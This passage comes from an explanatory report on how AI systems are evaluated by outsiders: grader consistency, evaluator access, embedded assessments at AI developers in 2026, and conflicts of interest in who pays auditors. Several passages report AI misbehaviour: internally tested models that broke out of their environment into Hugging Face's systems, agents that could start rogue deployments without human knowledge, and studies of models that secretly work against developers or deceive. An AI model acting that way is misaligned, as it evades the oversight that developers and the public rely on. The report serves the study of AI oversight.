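Finally, the evaluator should use the same grader for successive versions of a product. Huyen describes a score that rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The product may have improved, or a colleague may have made the grader more lenient by correcting a typo in its instructions. Goldfarb and colleagues finalize their written standards before they adjust the automated grader, so that they always change the grader to match the experts.

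An evaluator eventually has to replace its grader, because the products being tested may become more capable than the grader and developers may learn which answers get high scores. If the evaluator has saved all the old answers, it can run them through the new grader so that old and new versions have comparable scores. It can also use an open-weight model as the grader and keep its own copy, which the model's developer can't alter or withdraw between tests.

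## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer for access

The housing office needs only a customer account to test the system it plans to buy. But it can't use that account to find out whether the developer trained the model on leaked test questions, how many private runs came before the published one, or whether staff ignored a warning from their own tests. An evaluator would need access to the company's internal information to learn these things, and the company decides who gets access, what they see and often what they may repeat.

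So an outsider who sees little can conclude little, and one who sees a lot usually does so on the developer's terms. Some invented numbers show how the two problems combine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards have a serious fault. Let *d* be the chance that an evaluator would discover the fault, and *r* the chance that a discovered fault would reach the public report. If the evaluator never raises false alarms and the report mentions no fault, the chance that there is one anyway is

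0.2(1 − *dr*)/(1 − 0.2*dr*).

An evaluator with a customer account can publish everything (*r* = 1) but might have only a 5% chance of discovering the fault, so its clean report lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 19%. An evaluator inside the company, with a 70% chance of discovery and the same freedom to publish, would lower it to 7%. If the developer's terms kept half of such discoveries out of the report, a clean report would lower it only to 14%.

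On these numbers, accepting even rather bad terms for access is better than staying outside. The insider's clean report would be less informative than the outsider's only if fewer than about one in 14 of the insider's discoveries were published. But the reader has to know the terms, because someone who wrongly assumes that the evaluator could publish everything will put the risk at 7% when it is 14%.

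### Three levels of access

| Level of access | What the evaluator can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The answers of a released model | The account, and which version of the model replies |
| Early access | Versions of a model before release, sometimes with its private reasoning | Which versions, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents, usually from a desk in the developer's office | Entry, scope and redaction, meaning the removal of information from the report before publication |

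Early access lets an evaluator raise a concern before customers get the model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of abilities including deception, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks.

Evaluators who have only a public interface or early access to a model cannot see how the developer uses its models internally. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo does this kind of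 evaluation and has an interest in more of it, but the incident supports its argument.

Developers could build a copy of their internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that an outsider could hardly verify that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly. A developer's own summary figures are no substitute for direct access either. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but it missed the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

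Working on site can also be safer for the developer. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that someone could steal, while a visitor can use the company's own computers in a locked room. Nuclear plants, banks and meat factories have long had inspectors on the premises, as Charnock and colleagues note, although those inspectors usually have legal authority.

### Four assessments in 2026

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The METR employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. The account of it does not mention checking what happened after the system raised an alarm, such as whether a person reviewed the alarm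 in time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers a larger, overlapping exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

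None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could, however, remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, without asking for their approval, and made minor edits in response.

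Each company could also leave METR's exercise at any point before it approved its information, without anyone announcing that it had left. This can make an industry look safer than it is, even if every published finding is accurate. Suppose ten developers take part, five have a serious problem, and three of those five leave quietly. Readers would see seven results, two of them bad, and might conclude that 29% of developers have the problem rather than half. Four of the best-known developers stayed to the end, so the option to leave may have done no harm in this case.

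METR is unusually frank that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced both the design, including these terms, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator should drop claims it can't defend, but METR may not have applied the same standard to flattering claims, since no company would have complained about those.

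METR returned to OpenAI in July and August with Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. The material included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading the message board alone would have taken one person more than 3,300 hours at ten seconds an entry, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits.

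According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Being on site still let them ask how OpenAI had put the data together and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first had limitations.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from November, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't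 be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings raised concern that companies might soon have AI building more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for regulation.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, and a safety organisation might agree with it. But the redactions leave the people calling for regulation with METR's estimate and without most of the best evidence for it.

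### Promises in September and agreements in November

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI then published principles for such work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Each safety case must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's staff had followed the safety case's conditions. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

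OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced arrangements with four organisations, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
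| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |

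OpenAI chose the subjects but left the assessors some freedom within them. METR can set its own priorities for the training run it examines. Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment. OpenAI decides each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve the individual people Transluce sends. States likewise have to consent to individual international nuclear inspectors, so this requirement is not alarming in itself, but a developer could use it to keep out its most troublesome critics.

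For readers outside OpenAI, Goodfire is not an independent check in the same sense as the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will still publish some of what it learns and may well make the models safer.

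The rules on talking to staff are stricter than "employee-like" suggests. NPR reports that Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds that Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

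Such a rule protects the company from rumours and keeps assessors from misunderstanding offhand remarks. It works much less well for an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem, because the managers will learn of the conversation before it has really started.

The redaction terms also differ. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's terms are broader and cover any non-public information, which is nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. In return, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's managers, receives the complete report, including evidence the public will not see. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

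Giving developers time to fix a problem before publication is sensible when the finding would help an attacker. But an open-ended delay can have the same effect as a redaction, since developers replace their models so often that a late report may describe one nobody uses any more. A fixed delay, after which the evaluator publishes whether or not the developer has finished the fix, would meet most of the legitimate need for time.

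Like Transluce, Apollo Research kept the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement. It gives readers a rough idea of *r* in the calculation above, though it doesn't raise *r*.

### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers the interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

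OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's promise. Mowshowitz seems right both to be glad of the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, and to think it falls short of what Altman promised.

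Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired before the November announcement later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. NPR's account does not establish that OpenAI fired anyone for helping outside investigators, and people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Even so, employees who see a contact person fired may become more careful about what they tell the next assessor, whatever the reason for the firing.

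*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo itself was complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access the company intended to give, and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. The two may be describing the same offer, which Apollo takes to be the whole arrangement and OpenAI describes as a starting point.

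Nightingale judged the access too narrow to test the claims that Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If so, Apollo accepted terms it considered inadequate. An assessor that refuses such terms may get no access at all, and the developer can invite a less demanding assessor instead.

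The right to explain restrictions has proved useful here, because readers learned of the disagreement less than three weeks after the announcement instead of months later in a report's footnote. Chen's reaction also shows that using the right can annoy the company, whose cooperation the assessor needs for the rest of its four months.

### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues describe seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make, and recommend an option for each. They focus on risks from AI that developers use internally.

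| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
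| When | At the developer's discretion, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of these beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom to alert | Nobody, a senior employee, an oversight body or the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government if these fail |

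One proposal would reverse the usual burden of justifying access. The developer should grant any request for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and should say whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. The developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

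The November agreements meet only part of this. Transluce's agreement includes a route to an oversight committee, but the agreement lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI can refuse a request without meeting any stated criterion. The argument for continuous work is that developers change their monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. The Italian school inspections also support this, since the effect of one visit had disappeared by the second year.

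Developers reasonably worry that evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate offices, company computers and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Bank supervisors manage similar risks. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

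Legal exposure is harder to remove. After Capital One suffered a data breach, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators in may create similar records of its own failings, which a court could also order it to hand over. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage.

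To reassure developers, Charnock and colleagues mention a possible exit clause that would let a company withdraw before findings are published. This would probably persuade more companies to take part, but it would also allow the quiet departures that made the seven remaining developers look too good. If an exit clause is unavoidable, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the company used it.

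### From access to evidence, and from evidence to action

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of all this access useful. The title makes a fair point, because a developer can announce that six outsiders spent four months in its offices, and this sounds reassuring even if they could examine only one part of one model's training. A finding counts as evidence only if it could have come out differently. To produce such a finding, the evaluator needs a claim that the developer might fail to meet, enough material to test it, and permission to report the failure.

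Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly. For example, one claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Readers of the final report can then see whether the evaluator confirmed the claim, refuted it or couldn't tell. But a developer may state only the claims it expects the evaluator to confirm, so evaluators also need some freedom to investigate other questions.

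Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies have visibly acted on outside findings. It covers 1,120 distinct findings about leading models, drawn from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

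The company gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because a response counted only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and credited the outside finding. Many companies may have fixed a fault without saying so, or planned the fix before the outsiders reported it. The researchers also had to decide which responses were proportionate, and others might have decided differently. But a customer can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so the figure is a fair measure of how little the public could confirm.

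Most of these findings came from outside the companies, but embedded evaluators may have more influence because they can show a fault to the engineers responsible and check the fix the same week. METR's March pilot had this advantage. Some of the benefit of an embedded assessment may therefore never become public, so a thin report does not necessarily mean that the assessment was useless to the developer.

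### Reading a redacted conclusion

Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer has an adequate method for keeping test questions out of its training data, but the evaluator has removed the description of the method at the developer's request. A housing office reading the report can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion, so it has to judge the evaluator's independence and competence instead.

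Criticism from an evaluator that depends on the developer is more credible than praise, even when the same amount of evidence is redacted. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a partial example. It contradicted the company's own risk report, but a company that sells AI may not mind investors hearing that its models are improving quickly.

The gaps carry some information too, if the report marks them. Suppose that 30% of the passages in a draft contain bad news for the developer, and that the developer removes 60% of those passages and 20% of the others. The chance that a removed passage contained bad news is

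(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

Among the passages that remain, the share with bad news falls from 30% to about 18%. If the rules let the developer remove only genuine secrets, and it removed 20% of both kinds of passage, the share would stay at 30%. The reader would have less to read but no reason to suspect a slant. So a rule against removing findings because they are unfavourable, such as the one in Apollo's agreement, matters a good deal, provided somebody other than the developer can enforce it.

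Evaluators can help by saying what kind of information they removed, who asked them to remove it and whether their conclusion depends on it. METR's Frontier Risk Report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is more useful than saying nothing, but it is METR's own judgement, and METR admits that some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note. A second evaluator, with no stake in the first one's reputation, could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. The developer's secrets would be nearly as safe, and readers would no longer depend on a single organisation.

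The housing office is unlikely to get that for the developer's training data. The office can treat the redacted conclusion as modest evidence in the product's favour and rely on its own secret questions, which protect its test whether or not the hidden method works.

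## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer bidding for the housing office's contract might submit a report from an outside evaluator it hired. Even if the evaluator is competent and everything in the report is true, the office should ask how the evaluator got the job and who decides whether it is hired again.

### Leniency without lies

Suppose the evaluator earns £50,000 for a yearly test. The developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a good report and 50% of the time after a bad one. A bad report then costs the evaluator an expected £20,000 in next year's fees alone.

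Being chosen and paid by the client can sway an evaluator even if nobody offers a bribe. Evaluations involve many judgement calls, such as whether a vague reply counts as asking for the missing fact, or whether a fault belongs in the summary or deep in the report. An evaluator can settle each of them in the client's favour without writing anything false, and may not notice that it is doing so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

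The client's freedom to go elsewhere makes results less reliable even if every evaluator is honest, because honest evaluators differ in how strict they are. If each independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline product, a developer that can try four of them has a 76% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁴), and it only has to show the housing office that one. Stricter firms also lose clients over the years, so evaluations can become more lenient on average even if no firm changes its standards.

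Payment does less harm when the client can't choose the evaluator. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, but a company that dislikes the result can't take its application to another agency.

### Credit ratings

The standard example of the problem is the credit rating, an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer, who sells the debt, usually pays the agency that rates it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of the packages collapsed along with the housing market.

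That story fits the theory, but a crash has many causes. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, is more precise. It compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Both agencies rated the same companies, so the gap can't be explained by one agency having safer clients. A constant gap might only mean that one agency was stricter. A gap that grows with the money involved is harder to explain without bias. However, companies weren't assigned to agencies at random, and an agency may know its biggest clients better.

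In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so it seems that distance from the business side can help even within one company.

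### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in which factories could neither choose nor pay their auditors.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The state regulator certified the auditors and could decertify anyone who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping measurements.

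The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
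3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

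| System | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Their readings bunched at the limit, much as New York's exam scores had bunched at the pass mark.

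Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. As the table shows, some false reporting continued.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, as did 15 of the 34 firms active in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them. So the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. This result also counts against the pessimistic reading of Bazerman's argument, since the same firms reported more truthfully under different incentives.

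### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

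The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This was because honest reports changed what plants did when the reports were likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit.

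### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so comparing the groups doesn't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. An auditor who faced re-checks but depended on plants for work would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

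Some evidence from outside the random comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. In the old system, auditors who had recently faced a surprise re-check also reported more accurately. Higher pay can't have improved reporting just by making auditors richer, because audit firms working under both systems would then have reported more accurately in both. But it may have given auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

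The evidence from Gujarat supports using assignment, flat fees and re-checks together, with a bonus added later, so it doesn't prove that a central fund alone makes evaluators honest. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so the experiment didn't test whether a fund stays independent when the audited companies finance it. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for plant staff to befriend the people who do the re-checks.

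AI evaluations are easier to re-check than tests of factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a second tester can give the same questions to the same model version if the developer has kept it. But two evaluators looking for deception in a model may not agree on what to measure, which makes re-checking harder than it is for laboratories measuring particles with the same standard method.

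### Leaving the choice to developers

At present, AI developers mostly choose their outside evaluators, and often pay them. This arrangement needs no new law, and developers know which evaluators understand their systems. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, argued reasonably that companies' own assessments have advantages too. Insiders have better access to the relevant material, and a company may examine itself more thoroughly if it doesn't have to publish the results. NTIA still considered self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

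An outside evaluator that the developer picks may be nearly as forgiving as the developer's own staff. Refusing payment helps, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. METR, for example, takes no fee from Anthropic but still needs its invitation.

### Licensed verification organisations

Many American proposals would have the state license private evaluators, usually called independent verification organisations. The state would set the safety outcomes, and the licensed organisations would compete to certify that developers meet them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the rationale that legislators understand these systems less well than developers do and can't update rules fast enough, whereas private specialists can. Licensing can also keep out incompetent evaluators.

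Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 creating a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. LawAI says the bill failed, while Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November, list it as enacted in September in a form that creates a licence but doesn't require developers to use a licensed organisation.

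LawAI objects that developers would typically still select and pay the organisation that certifies them. Good evidence supports this objection. Before 2008, banks shopped for favourable ratings among credit rating agencies that had official government status, and Gujarat's regulator had certified every auditor who filed false readings. Licensing limits developers to approved firms, but they can still look for the most lenient one. If a certificate also protects the developer in court, a lenient certifier becomes more valuable to the developer.

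A licensing body could reduce the problem by re-checking a sample of assessments and withdrawing licences from evaluators that are too lenient. Reputation might also help. Duflo and colleagues suggest that firms have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them in the market, but add that American experience shows even then reputation isn't enough without oversight.

### Insurers who stake their own money

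LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a certifier, which keeps its fee when something goes wrong, an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for damage that far exceeds the premium. The insurer therefore has a reason to want an accurate assessment, even if the developer picks it and pays the premium.

This works best for harms that are common and small enough for an insurer to cover. If a housing system gives wrong advice a few hundred times a year, an insurer can learn from the claims and raise the premium. In a catastrophe, though, an insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay or than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage, and the policy covers the first £1 billion. The expected damage is £1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only £10 million, so it has no financial reason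 to spend more than that each year on preventing the accident.

Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Because they compete for customers, an insurer that has never faced a large claim may underestimate the danger for years while taking business from more careful rivals. An insurer might not publish what it learned, either. The housing office could infer something about the risk from the premium, but an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and these may not include the harm to a family that never claims rent support it could have had.

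### Government testers

A tax-funded public body does not depend on repeat business from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is a government organisation with considerable technical expertise that has tested several leading models before their release.

The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards in general. This mattered because GPT-5.5 was unusually good at cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it had. The public had to rely on the company's word about the fix, even though a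 capable and financially independent tester had found the original fault.

The United States has a similar gap on paper. An executive order from June 2026 lets the government review advanced models before release, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the reviews are explicitly voluntary and that the order disclaims any power to license or approve a model. The law firm expects that companies could come to feel they must take part. Outsiders may struggle to judge how demanding the reviews are. On the day officials were due to brief companies on the framework, the White House would not say whether it planned to make the framework public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

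Giving a government tester more power would fix one problem but worsen another, because governments have their own interests in AI. They want their country's companies to do well, and they buy those companies' products. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while the president was calling a deal with the company "possible" and the National Security Agency was reportedly using one of Anthropic's unreleased models. Any result from a government test of that model could have pleased or embarrassed someone in the administration. The same week, the Commerce Department reportedly dropped a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as its choice to run the US testing centre when he was already joining, and gave the job to someone else. That decision may have been sensible, but it shows that ministers and officials can replace a public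 tester's management at short notice.

As the Kings River dispute showed, public agencies with no profits at stake can still have their own plans to defend. A government tester would be more credible if it had funding for a fixed term, published its methods and didn't answer to the department that buys the models.

### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat package. A law would make developers pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running the administrator. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. Several of the proposal's writers work for AI evaluation organisations and so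 might benefit from such a fund, as might most people who know the field.

This deals directly with both sources of leniency, because a developer couldn't reward an evaluator with another contract or shop around for a better result. However, it has few complete precedents. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. American companies pay compulsory fees to a board that oversees financial auditors, but the fees fund supervision, and the companies still hire the auditors themselves. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt even this smaller change.

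Voluntary funds are easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its sites. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

The fund's administrator would also become powerful. It could assign harsh evaluators to difficult developers and lenient ones to developers it favoured, so developers would have reason to lobby over who ran it. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would limit this. But few evaluators understand the most advanced systems, so a random choice might select someone who doesn't, or someone who used to work for the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's affairs. That would suit AI, but it would also give the evaluator more time to become friendly with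 the developer's staff.

The bonus for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. The researchers in Gujarat could compare one number with another, but a report on whether a model deceives its developers may have no second reading to compare with. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker could also lead evaluators to guess what the re-checker will say.

### What the rules require in December 2026

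Four sets of rules show how far lawmakers and companies have moved from the usual arrangement. Only the two American statutes legally require audits. The EU code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the White House Accord are both voluntary.

| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The developer | Normally the developer | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
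| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No designating body specified, so presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Not covered in Kalkar and colleagues' summary |
| White House Accord (2026) | The developer | Presumably the developer | An independent committee of the developer's board |
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since 2023) | The employer or the software's seller | Normally whoever selects | The public, in summary |

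The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asks signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose risks on a very large scale, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, but failed to appoint any. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

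The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer judges who is qualified, and it could fail to find anyone by offering terms that a careful evaluator would refuse. The code does require the developer to explain itself to the AI Office, which could notice if the same company kept failing to find an evaluator.

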